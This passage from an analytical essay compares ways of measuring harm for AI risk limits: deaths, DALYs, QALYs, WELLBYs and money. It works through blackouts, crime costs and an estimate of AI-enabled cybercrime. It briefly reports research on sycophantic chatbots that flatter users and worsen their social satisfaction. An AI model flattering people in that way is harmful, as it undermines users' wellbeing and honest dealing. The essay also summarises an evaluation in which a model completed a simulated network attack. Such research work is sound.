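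The economist Kip Viscusi found a way to avoid relying on that correlation. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, derived a formula based on what people spend on their health:

loss that induces one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each additional dollar that people spend on health

The value of a statistical life is the total amount people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one death. Suppose it is $10 million, and people spend 10 cents of each additional dollar on health. A loss of $100 million then cuts health spending by $10 million, which is enough to cause one death. This calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that the lost health spending would have saved one life per $10 million. If much of it would have bought treatments that do little good, the loss causes fewer deaths.

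Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, updated the estimate to one death per $108.5 million, with a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million, for 2019. A loss of $10 billion at 2019 prices then converts as follows:

- Central estimate: $10,000 million ÷ $108.5 million = 92 deaths
- Low estimate: $10,000 million ÷ $133.8 million = 75 deaths
- High estimate: $10,000 million ÷ $83.1 million = 120 deaths

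Keeney's figures would give 870 or 2,000 deaths for the same loss. Adjusting them for inflation would narrow the gap but not close it. The range of 75 to 120 leaves out this disagreement about method, so it greatly understates the uncertainty.

The result would also be nearly impossible to check against death records. About 3 million Americans die each year, and 92 more deaths spread over several years would not show up in any excess-mortality study. In Spain, researchers had trouble confirming about 150 deaths that occurred within three days.

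### Deaths caused and deaths equally bad

Broughel and Viscusi's estimate of $108.5 million per death is the wrong exchange rate between money and deaths, because it measures how many deaths a loss would cause rather than how many deaths would be as bad as the loss. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, a $10 billion loss is as bad as about 700 deaths. That is more than seven times the 92 deaths the loss would cause by Broughel and Viscusi's estimate. The two figures use different price years, but this explains little of the gap.

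The gap exists because people spend most of their money on things other than health. In the example above, a household that loses a dollar cuts its health spending by 10 cents and its other spending or saving by 90 cents. Counting only induced deaths ignores the 90 cents. That is acceptable if the criterion is meant to cover only deaths, but a criterion meant to cover economic harm should use the 700. Adding the 92 induced deaths to the 700 would count the lost health spending twice.

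Analysts can more safely add induced deaths to the deaths measured during an outage, because the two counts should overlap little. People who freeze in a blackout die within days, while lost income mostly affects health later.

Deaths are often only a small part of the cost of an outage. A common estimate of the economic losses from the Texas storm is $130 billion, though this includes damage from burst pipes and other effects of the cold. At $14.2 million each, the 702 excess deaths come to about $10 billion. Even if the loss estimate were three times too high, the value assigned to the deaths would still be less than a quarter of the economic loss.

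Both calculations leave out some harms. Hospital admissions for respiratory problems rose in New York during the 2003 blackout, but a count of deaths excludes the patients who recovered. It also excludes the millions of Texans who spent days in the cold and dark without lasting harm. A failure of payment systems that killed nobody would count only through lost income, even if it left a whole country unable to buy food for a day.

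Death counts can also miss people who die months later. Manjula Shah, an 85-year-old from Austin, died of hypothermia in the Texas blackout, and her husband Lalji died four months later. In a report by the Texas radio station KUT, republished by HPPR, their daughter said she thinks he died because her mother was gone. The official count excludes him, and an excess-death estimate for a single week could not include him.

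A count of deaths also doesn't measure how much life each person lost. In Spain, 98 of the estimated 167 excess deaths were among women over 84, some of whom may have had only days to live. Each of their deaths counts the same as that of a 30-year-old who dies in a fire started by a candle.

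## Counting harm in healthy years of life lost

Health researchers deal with this problem by counting the years of life lost. If the 30-year-old would otherwise have lived to 80, the death in the candle fire counts as 50 years lost, while the death of an 88-year-old woman with four years left counts as four. Illness and injury can be measured in the same unit by counting a year in poor health as the loss of part of a year.

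### DALYs and QALYs

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures loss. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to illness and injury:

DALYs = years of life lost (YLL) + years lived with disability (YLD)

YLL = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = cases × duration in years × disability weight

The disability weight runs from 0 for good health to 1 for a state as bad as death. "Disability" here means any departure from good health, including a week of diarrhoea.

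The World Health Organization (WHO) uses DALYs to compare contaminants in water, and WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* show the calculation for rotavirus, a stomach infection, in developed countries:

- Mild diarrhoea for 7 days, in 97.5% of cases: 0.1 × 7/365 × 0.975 = 0.0019
- Severe diarrhoea for 7 days, in 2.5% of cases: 0.23 × 7/365 × 0.025 = 0.0001
- Death of a very young child, in 0.015% of cases: 1 × 70 × 0.00015 = 0.0105

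The total is 0.0125 DALYs per case, or about four and a half days of healthy life. Only one case in 6,700 is fatal, but those deaths make up 84% of the burden.

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures the health people have, so its weights run the other way, from 1 for full health to 0 for a state as bad as death:

QALYs = sum of (years in each state × quality weight of that state)

A hypothetical patient has a stroke at 60. Without it, she would have lived another 20 years at a quality of 0.9, which is 18 QALYs. With it, she lives 12 years at 0.6, which is 7.2, so she loses 10.8 QALYs. In DALYs, the loss is 8 years of life plus 4.8 years for disability (12 × 0.4), or 12.8. The DALY figure is higher because it measures her loss from full health, while the QALY figure measures it from the 0.9 she would have had without the stroke.

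Havelaar and Melse (2003) explain in *Quantifying public health risk in the WHO Guidelines for Drinking-Water Quality* that QALYs are mostly used for clinical decisions about individual patients, while the DALY is a measure for whole populations. The DALY is therefore the more natural choice for a tolerance criterion.

### Where the weights come from

Researchers often set QALY weights with the time trade-off. They ask people to choose between ten years with a condition and a shorter time in full health, and vary the shorter time until the two seem equally good. Someone who settles on seven years gives the condition a weight of 0.7. In the standard gamble, people choose between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that either cures them or kills them. If they would accept the treatment only when its chance of success is at least 85%, the weight is 0.85. The same person can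 easily give both answers, because someone who strongly dislikes risking death will insist on a high chance of a cure.

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates the harm from diseases and injuries worldwide, has changed its method more than once. According to Havelaar and Melse, its first weights reflected how far a condition interfered with procreation, work, education and recreation. Critics objected that these weights left out pain, anxiety and depression. Physicians and public health scientists then met several times to agree on weights for 22 conditions, which they used as reference points for most of the others. They placed deafness between 0.24 and 0.36, and blindness, paraplegia and major depression between 0.50 and 0.70.

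Since its 2010 edition, the GBD has relied on surveys of the public. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and say which of them is healthier. A statistical model then estimates the gap between the two conditions from how many respondents agree. The gap is large if 95% pick the same person and small if 55% do. These comparisons don't show how close any condition is to death, so respondents in the 2010 survey also compared health programmes. If preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness seems as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 0.2.

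### How far countries agree

The 2010 study concluded that people in very different places judge health problems similarly. The answers from each survey had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These correlations are strong evidence that people agree about which conditions are worse, but weaker evidence that they agree about how bad each condition is, because two countries' answers could correlate perfectly even if one country gave every condition half the weight that the other did.

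*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* acknowledges that researchers still dispute the conclusion. That study repeated the exercise in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden for 255 health states. In *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) object that the universal weights come mainly from North America, Australia and Europe, with few participants in Asia. National studies fill this gap unevenly. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* found 46 studies. Of these, 35 covered a single country, and South Korea and the Netherlands accounted for 17 of those.

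Some of the apparent disagreement between countries about disability weights is probably due to differences in study methods. *Review of disability weight studies* found widely varying values for similar health states, in studies that used different respondents, descriptions of the condition and valuation methods. The review still supports a single global set of weights, because totals are otherwise hard to compare. A developer selling a product in 100 countries has the same reason to use a single set.

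The weights may matter less than this debate suggests. Havelaar and Melse describe a Dutch study of *Campylobacter*, a cause of food poisoning. Under alternative assumptions, the study's highest estimate of the disease burden was about 2.5 times its lowest. They conclude that uncertainty about how many people fall ill usually matters more than uncertainty about the weights. The exception is illness that is both mild and common, because moving a weight from 0.05 to 0.15 triples the total, while moving one from 0.80 to 0.90 raises it by only about an eighth. Minor injuries pose the same difficulty when analysts convert them into fractions of a death.

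### One limit for cancer and diarrhoea

WHO also uses the DALY to set limits on tolerable harm. Its limit for drinking water is one millionth of a DALY per person per year. That is about half a minute of healthy life per person each year, or one healthy year across a city of a million people.

The limit grew out of an older one for cancer. WHO had long accepted a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 from a contaminant, and the 2004 edition of WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* converts this into DALYs. Its example is kidney cancer from bromate, a chemical that forms when waterworks disinfect water with ozone. The average patient falls ill at 65, and 60% die of the disease, which comes to 11.4 DALYs per case. Spreading the risk over a 70-year life gives

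(1/100,000 ÷ 70) × 11.4 = 1.6 millionths of a DALY per person per year

which WHO treats as roughly one millionth. For a germ that causes watery diarrhoea and kills 1 in 100,000 of the people it makes ill, WHO calculates that the same limit allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, or roughly 1 in 10 over a lifetime. The limit therefore tolerates about 10,000 cases of diarrhoea for each case of cancer.

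The permitted risk for any hazard is one millionth divided by the burden of a single case. The table shows this calculation with WHO's figures, including those for *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea.

| Hazard | DALYs per case | Permitted risk per year | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer from bromate | 11.4 | 1 in 11.4 million | 1 in 163,000 |
| Rotavirus, developed countries | 0.0125 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 180 |
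| *Cryptosporidium* | 0.0015 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 21 |

A common unit is most useful when reducing one risk increases another. Treating drinking water with ozone kills *Cryptosporidium* but produces bromate, so it reduces diarrhoea but increases cancer. Havelaar and Melse describe a Dutch study that compared the two effects in DALYs and found that the benefit clearly outweighed the harm. That result depended heavily on estimating the actual cancer risk, whereas regulators of toxic chemicals normally make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Similarly, DALY figures for AI-enabled bioweapons and AI-enabled fraud would not be comparable if the first were a worst-case estimate and the second a best guess.

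WHO's limit is looser in practice than it looks. Countries may adopt a limit 10 or 100 times higher if people already face a heavy burden of disease from other sources. The limit also applies to each hazard separately, so water with ten hazards at the limit would cause ten times the tolerable burden. WHO cautions that its limits for individual chemicals may not directly reflect the DALY target, because many are based on doses at which studies found no harm. Havelaar and Melse observe that thresholds like one millionth often seem to be based more on the decimal system than on scientific argument or public debate. The limit has still lasted, and WHO lists no change to it among the key updates in the newest edition.

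### A life-years index for disasters

DALYs cover only health, so a flood that destroys 10,000 empty houses costs none. The economist Ilan Noy proposed an index that includes such losses, which he described in a 2015 column for VoxEU. It has three parts:

life-years lost = years lost to deaths + (people affected × 0.054 × 3) + 0.25 × (damage ÷ yearly income per person)

The first part is the same as YLL. The second gives everyone who was injured or otherwise affected a disability weight of 0.054 for three years. Noy took that weight from WHO, which uses it for anxiety about the diagnosis of an uncomplicated disease. The third part converts damaged property into the time people would need to earn its value. Noy reduces that time by 75% because people spend much of their time on things other than paid work.

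Suppose a storm kills 100 people who each had 40 years left, affects 50,000 others and does $1 billion of damage. The deaths account for 4,000 lost life-years, and the people affected add 8,100. If the average income is $10,000, the damage adds 25,000, for a total of 37,100. If it is $50,000, the damage adds 5,000, for a total of 17,100. Noy intends this difference because he holds that lives have equal value everywhere but that losing a dollar hurts more in a poor country.

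By this measure, the world lost 1,367 million life-years to disasters between 1980 and 2012, and high-income countries bore only 3.1% of the loss. In *Comparing the direct human impact of natural disasters*, Noy (2015) estimates that New Zealand lost 180,000 life-years to the Christchurch earthquakes of 2011 and that Thailand lost 2,644,000 to flooding around Bangkok in the same year. That is about 15 days per person in both countries. Doan and Noy (2021) later applied the index to the COVID-19 pandemic.

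The index implies an exchange rate between money and death that Noy did not choose directly. In a country with an income of $80,000 per person, 40 lost years equal $12.8 million of damage. This is close to the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life.

The second part is the weak point. PreventionWeb's *The age of innocence* raises many objections to how the index combines its parts, and the Texas blackout shows how strongly the result depends on the assumed duration. If 20 million people had a weight of 0.054 for the 42 hours that the power was out on average, the disruption would amount to about 5,200 lost life-years. If the weight applied for Noy's three years, the total would be 3.2 million. The 702 excess deaths would add about 10,500 life-years at 15 years each, which is most of the human harm under the shorter duration but less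 than 1% under the longer one. Three years may be reasonable for a family whose house flooded, but a developer who used the index for infrastructure attacks would have to set the duration for each scenario.

### Years of wellbeing

The wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) replaces health with how people rate their lives. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If blackmail lowers 1,000 victims' life satisfaction by two points for six months, the harm is 1,000 WELLBYs. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argues that the measure can capture freedom and relationships as well as mental health.

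The British government has adopted the WELLBY method. In 2020, the Treasury strengthened the wellbeing section of its manual for appraising policies, and it then issued separate guidance, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*. The method still has gaps. For instance, there has been no equivalent for children, although a researcher at the London School of Economics has proposed one, according to a briefing by the school's Centre for Economic Performance (CEP).

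Adding up WELLBYs requires every point on the scale to be worth the same, as What Works Wellbeing (2020) explains. A fall from 8 to 7 must be as bad as a fall from 3 to 2, and one person's 7 must mean the same as another's. Deaths are harder to include because the analyst has to decide which score is no better than being dead. Someone who dies with a life satisfaction of 7 loses seven WELLBYs for each year of life lost if that score is 0, but five if it is 2. The life-satisfaction scale doesn't determine that score, so a WELLBY total that includes deaths depends on a judgement that many people would rather not make.

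### Hardly anyone has applied this to AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to express harm from AI in DALYs, QALYs or WELLBYs. Recent severity scales for AI use other units. For example, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses deaths, dollars and lost jobs, while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes each kind of harm separately. Raman and colleagues suggest that measuring intolerable risks by quality of life instead of lives lost might considerably change people's appetite for risk, but they don't calculate an example.

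Mental-health harm from chatbots is the obvious place to start, because there is already enough research for a scoping review (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*). But most studies don't measure what a DALY or WELLBY calculation needs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. It measured wellbeing as the average of six questions, including ones on loneliness, social support and life satisfaction, but calculating WELLBYs would require the life-satisfaction answers on their own.

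Causal evidence is scarcer. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) note in *Optimising for Flourishing* that few studies compare chatbot users with non-users. One randomised trial they review compared text with voice chatbots but had no group without a chatbot. In another, people who used a more sycophantic chatbot (one that flatters and agrees too readily) for three weeks became less satisfied with their in-person social life.

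The effects may not all be harmful. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that relationship-seeking AI temporarily improved their mood but had no lasting benefit for their wellbeing. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) is more hopeful and points out that even a small effect matters when millions of people talk to chatbots every day.

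An invented example shows what the calculation might look like. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and each year causes a six-month episode of major depression in 1 in 100,000 of them. With a weight of 0.6, the middle of the older GBD range, that is

1,000 cases × 0.5 years × 0.6 = 300 DALYs

or 3 millionths of a DALY per user per year, three times WHO's limit for a hazard in drinking water. Ten suicides among users with 60 years left to live would add another 600 DALYs and bring the total to nine times the limit. Harm on this scale would be almost invisible among 100 million people, many of whom would have become depressed anyway, so a developer could exceed the drinking-water limit without any study detecting it.

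The drinking-water limit may not be right for a chatbot, because people choose to use a chatbot but need water and can't easily avoid what is in it. Havelaar and Melse note that whether a risk is voluntary makes a large difference to whether people accept it, and that DALYs don't reflect this.

### Age and discounting

Counting lost years gives less weight to the deaths of old people. A limit of 1,000 lost years would allow 20 deaths among people with 50 years left, or 250 among people with four. A developer could in theory meet the limit by shifting risk from young adults to nursing home residents.

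Havelaar and Melse reply that the DALY is a tool for comparing harm to populations, not a judgment of whose death is more worth preventing. That describes its purpose fairly, but a limit in DALYs would still permit more deaths among the old than among the young. A more practical remedy is to also cap the risk to any individual, as the FAA does for rocket launches.

Early versions of the GBD study also made two optional adjustments. They gave some ages more weight because of their economic and social importance, and they discounted future years. At a discount rate of 3%, the 70 years that a small child loses count as 29, and the 10 years that an old person loses count as 8.5, so the child's death counts as about three times as bad as the old person's instead of seven times. The GBD study dropped both adjustments in 2010. It also assumes the same life expectancy everywhere, so that a death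 in a poor country doesn't count for less.

### Disability

A more serious objection is that QALYs give less weight to the deaths of disabled people. Suppose a faulty medical AI kills two people who each had 30 years to live, one of whom was paralysed and had a quality weight of 0.7. The paralysed person's death counts as a loss of 21 QALYs, and the other person's as a loss of 30. Disability advocates regard this as discrimination, and many people with disabilities rate their own lives higher than outsiders do.

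American law reflects the objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of medical treatments, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to determine which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars Medicare from using such a threshold to decide what to cover. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added a similar restriction on the evidence that Medicare may use when it negotiates drug prices. These rules concern health care, so they wouldn't stop a safety regulator from counting harm in QALYs. The Department of Transportation already draws on QALY research for its injury fractions. An American regulator who proposed a QALY limit for AI could still expect opposition.

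DALYs avoid part of the problem. Their standard formula takes the years lost to a death from a life table and ignores the victim's health, so both deaths in the example count as 30 lost years. This causes some double counting. If one accident paralyses a man and another later kills him, the two losses can add up to more years than he had. For a tolerance criterion, that seems a small error compared with giving disabled people's lives a lower value. Critics who think it wrong to give a disability any negative weight would still object, but without such a weight, an accident that paralyses a thousand people would count as harmless.

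### Rights and institutions

A faked recording that swings an election adds no DALYs unless somebody falls ill. If a government uses AI surveillance to find and imprison 1,000 journalists, and they stay healthy, the DALY count is also close to zero. WELLBYs capture more of this harm, since prisoners are presumably less satisfied with their lives. But a WELLBY total would still leave out most of what the country lost, and it would leave out all of it if nobody noticed the surveillance.

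One reply is that a health measure doesn't need to cover every harm, because a criterion can use DALYs for bodily and mental harm and another measure for the rest. Ruan and colleagues propose a broader index that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They add safeguards so that a gain in one area can't hide a serious loss in another, which means harms can't be traded freely against each other where the losses are most serious. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the weights against data or tested the framework in a field trial.

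## Counting harm in money

An index that combines financial, physical and emotional harm needs a weight for each. One way to set the weights is to express every harm in money. Economists ask how much people would pay to avoid each physical or emotional harm, then add those amounts to the financial losses.

Safeguards are also paid for in money, so developers can compare their cost directly with the harm they prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents two expected deaths. An analyst who counted only deaths would reject it, because $25 million per death prevented is well above the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life. But if the safeguard also prevents $30 million of expected losses from cyberattacks, the remaining cost is $20 million, or $10 million per death prevented, and the safeguard is worth buying.

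Putting a price on harm also makes trade-offs visible. A developer who buys one safeguard and turns down a more expensive one has put a rough ceiling on what preventing a death is worth, but outsiders can't object to an unwritten price. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising British government proposals, argues that leaving the risk of death out of an appraisal would in effect give human safety a value of zero.

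### The price of a small risk

To see where the value of a statistical life comes from, suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $142 to remove the hazard, the group would pay

100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million

to prevent one expected death. Dividing one person's $142 by the 0.00001 reduction in risk gives the same answer. Nobody in the group has named a price for their own life, and the Treasury makes the same point about its British equivalent, the value of a prevented fatality.

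Researchers can infer such payments from behavior. People already consider safety when they choose jobs and buy products, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes. If a job carries an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 a year more than an otherwise identical safe job, the workers who are just willing to take it value a statistical life at $14.2 million. It is difficult to find jobs that are otherwise identical and workers who know the risk.

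The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. The 56% increase comes from adjusting for inflation and income growth under a method the department set in 2013, not from new research showing that Americans place a higher value on reducing their risk of death.

Britain separately values a prevented fatality, a year of life expectancy and a QALY. The Treasury uses the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* for the first. It values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, a Treasury minister told Parliament in *Cost Benefit Analysis* (Livermore, 2025). At that rate, 40 lost years in full health are valued at £2.8 million before discounting. Spreading the American $14.2 million over the same 40 years gives $355,000 a year, roughly three times the British figure after adjusting for inflation and the exchange rate.

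British agencies also disagree with one another. NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to buy, generally used £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). A lower figure makes some sense for a health service with a limited budget, but it means the government had at least two prices for a healthy year. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework that would make the prices per life, per year and per QALY consistent while letting departments keep their own estimation methods.

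The £70,000 figure comes from surveys of what people would pay. The Treasury considers such surveys less reliable than evidence from people's behavior, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent. It recommends them only when there is no good behavioral evidence.

There is also disagreement about whether to value children's lives more highly than adults'. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, and Kip Viscusi told it in 2023 that its approach had "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A developer whose chatbot is popular with teenagers would have to decide whether to use a higher value for them.

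### What a crime costs

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, puts a monetary value on harms that have no market price. In *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026) add up what people in England and Wales spend to prevent crime, what victims lose, and what police and courts spend in response. Crimes against individuals cost about £61 billion that year. Physical and emotional harm to victims made up 47% of the total, compared with 12% for stolen or damaged property.

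They define that harm as the reduction in the victim's quality of life. British appraisals measure such reductions in QALYs and then value them in money, so the money values can be converted back into QALYs. The table uses the Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026), which updates the costs of policing, and converts the harm at £70,000 per QALY.

| Crime | Physical and emotional harm | The same harm in healthy time | Total cost |
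|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | £2,247,260 | 32 years | £3,832,980 |
| Rape | £26,340 | 137 days | £42,200 |
| Violence with injury | £9,060 | 47 days | £15,880 |
| Domestic burglary | £1,420 | 7 days | £7,710 |
| Cybercrime against an individual | £270 | 1.4 days | £750 |

At these prices, 85 rapes count as the same physical and emotional harm to victims as one homicide. Many people will find that rate shocking, or too low, but they can at least see it and dispute it. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that pricing such crimes may seem reductive to victims and can't capture all the harm to people. They use money as a "common metric" to put financial and non-financial costs on the same scale.

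The last column would be a poor source for the price of a death because police, courts and prisons account for £1.1 million of the £3.8 million cost of a homicide, and most deaths from a faulty medical AI would not lead to a murder inquiry. The implied police cost is also unstable. It rose from about £12,000 to £498,000 per homicide when the Home Office switched to a newer survey of police work, which raised the total by 15% even though the estimated harm to victims stayed the same.

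The £750 figure for cybercrime is even less suitable for measuring AI harm. It covers viruses and hacking that affect individuals, which are very different from an attack that shuts down a hospital. It leaves out businesses, and it includes no police costs because the older data had no category for cybercrime.

### What a power cut costs

Economists measure the harm from power outages using the value of lost load, which is how much customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of supply. They can estimate it by asking customers, looking at what firms spend on backup generators, or calculating the output firms lose without power. The value is normally far above the price of the electricity, because a household that loses a few dollars' worth of power may also lose its heating and the food in its freezer.

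The hypothetical attack left 10 million people without power for three days, or 720 million person-hours. If each person would have used one kilowatt on average, including their share of the power used by shops and workplaces, the lost supply is 720,000 megawatt-hours. At an invented value of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the disruption costs $7.2 billion. The death rates from past blackouts implied about 40 to 600 deaths, which add $0.6 billion to $8.5 billion at $14.2 million each. Deaths could therefore make up 7% to 54% of the total, provided that customers didn't already count the danger to their lives when they valued the electricity.

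A single price per megawatt-hour does not account for how long a blackout lasts, when it happens or who loses power. The third day of a winter blackout is much worse than the first hour of one in spring, and a megawatt-hour matters more to a hospital than to an aluminium smelter. A developer who uses a value estimated from outages of an hour or two will probably underestimate the harm from a long outage.

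### A dollar estimate of AI-enabled cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply money to AI directly. They want a way to compare developers' capability thresholds, and propose to translate them into expected harm. For each type of cyberattack,

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

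The approach builds on two papers from 2025. In *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling*, Murray and colleagues set out six steps: define scenarios, model each one, estimate the risk without AI, choose test results that indicate danger, estimate how much AI helps the attacker, and add up the results. Their method draws on human experts and language models that simulate experts, and uses repeated random draws to show how uncertain the total is. In *Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse*, Barrett and colleagues apply this kind of modelling to cyberattacks and estimate the probability of success at each stage. They consulted a panel of human experts on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company.

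Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and her co-authors reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined one survey of British businesses, one of American individuals, and figures for global cybersecurity spending. For comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion.

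Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, accounts for 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That makes $80 billion. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed:

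80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This counts only additional attempts, so there is no baseline to subtract. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the assumed success rate is 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs. Across all ten types, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year.

They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act use in defining catastrophic risk. The table shows the added harm in billions of dollars a year for different kinds of access and different estimates of existing cybercrime.

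| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The same, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion even at the low end of the range. For the central estimate to fall below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them.

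The inputs are much weaker than the table suggests. Anterola and colleagues call their parameters illustrative, and they chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also assumed the effects of vetting and safety filters rather than measuring them. They compare a yearly total, most of which comes from millions of small crimes, with SB-53's threshold for a single incident, and they warn that exceeding $1 billion on their scale doesn't mean crossing that threshold.

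In one of the paper's own checks, the model can never complete the simulated attack and so adds nothing to attacks on large companies, yet the total is still $49.9 billion. A yearly limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to models with no unusual hacking ability, because they help with phishing and common malware. Either the limit is too strict for a yearly total, since it allows a model to raise global cybercrime by only 0.2%, or the assumptions about ordinary crime are too pessimistic. The assumptions may well be too pessimistic, because the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. If better defenses cancelled three-quarters of the harm from the less skilled attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

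The 60% success rate is doubtful too. Multiplying the stage-by-stage probabilities of Barrett and colleagues gives

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

or 8.4%, about a seventh as high. Using this figure instead would lower the total to about $52 billion, so the comparison with $1 billion survives. But the estimate can't show precisely how dangerous Mythos Preview is, and Anterola and colleagues don't use it for that. They would require stronger safeguards for any model that reliably completes the simulated attack at least some of the time, and say that this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

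The $500 billion figure also leaves out much of the harm that the Home Office counts. It covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defense, but not distress, which makes up more than a third of the cost the Home Office assigns to a cybercrime. It also excludes the deaths of patients when ransomware hits a hospital.

### No figure for biological attacks

In their model, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in whatever unit suits the domain. They use dollars for cyberattacks but casualties for biological attacks, because converting deaths into money would add another disputed number. They note that the value of a statistical life could still be used to convert deaths into dollars.

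So far, too little evidence has been found to set a biological threshold. Records of past cyberattacks show how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that experts have to estimate all three. No existing test covers every stage from planning an attack to releasing a pathogen while also being hard enough for current models and widely accepted by developers.

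This leaves a developer with a rough dollar figure for cybercrime but none for biological weapons, which may be the larger danger. The gap is easy to overlook because a dollar total looks complete even when it omits the worst harm.

### Richer and poorer victims

People with more money will pay more to avoid the same risk, so the value of a statistical life rises with income. If it rose in proportion to income, it would be $1.42 million in a country with a tenth of American incomes. A limit of $1 billion in harm would then permit about 70 deaths in the United States and 700 in the poorer country. A developer could reduce its measured harm by testing risky products in the poorer country.

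Using one value for everyone avoids this. The US Department of Transportation publishes a single figure for each year, and a developer could do the same for all its users. Choosing the figure would still be hard, because most of the evidence comes from rich countries. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) say in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that their values rely on extrapolation, and they call for more research in low- and middle-income countries. They also want analysts to show separately who bears the costs and who gets the benefits.

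Treating every dollar of financial loss equally, on the other hand, understates the harm to poor households. The Treasury allows analysts to correct for this with a weight:

weight = (median income of the country ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Under the UK Treasury's income weights, a £1,000 loss to households with half the median income counts as about £2,460, and the same loss to households with twice the median counts as about £410. The Treasury also requires analysts to show the unweighted result. The weights could matter a great deal for AI-enabled fraud, because without them a scam that takes small sums from millions of poor people might seem less harmful than one large theft from a bank.

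### Stolen money and destroyed wealth

A monetary measure of harm can also include losses that leave society as a whole little worse off. Haslam and colleagues count the staff time that insurers spend on claims as a cost of crime, but they exclude the payouts, which only move money from the insurer to the victim. If an AI product takes $1 billion of sales from a competitor, the competitor's accounts show a large loss, but customers may be better off.

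If a thief's gain offsets the victim's loss, the stolen money doesn't count as a cost to society. For fraud against the public sector, the Treasury does count it, by treating the money as if it had left society and ignoring the fraudster's gain. The Home Office puts the cost of a fraud against an individual in 2023–24 at £2,880, of which £1,010 is the victim's financial loss. Leaving out that loss would still leave £1,870, most of the total, for such things as distress, lost work, health care and prevention.

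The $500 billion estimate includes defensive spending, so a country that doubled its cybersecurity budget could appear to suffer more harm in a year when attacks fell. A limit on harm from AI should specify whether stolen money and defensive spending count, or developers will choose the definitions that suit them.

### From one death to a million

The value of a statistical life becomes less informative as the risk grows. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death could not pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, and would almost certainly not accept that sum in exchange for dying. The Treasury says its values, which are averages from population samples, are not for use in emergencies or rescues.

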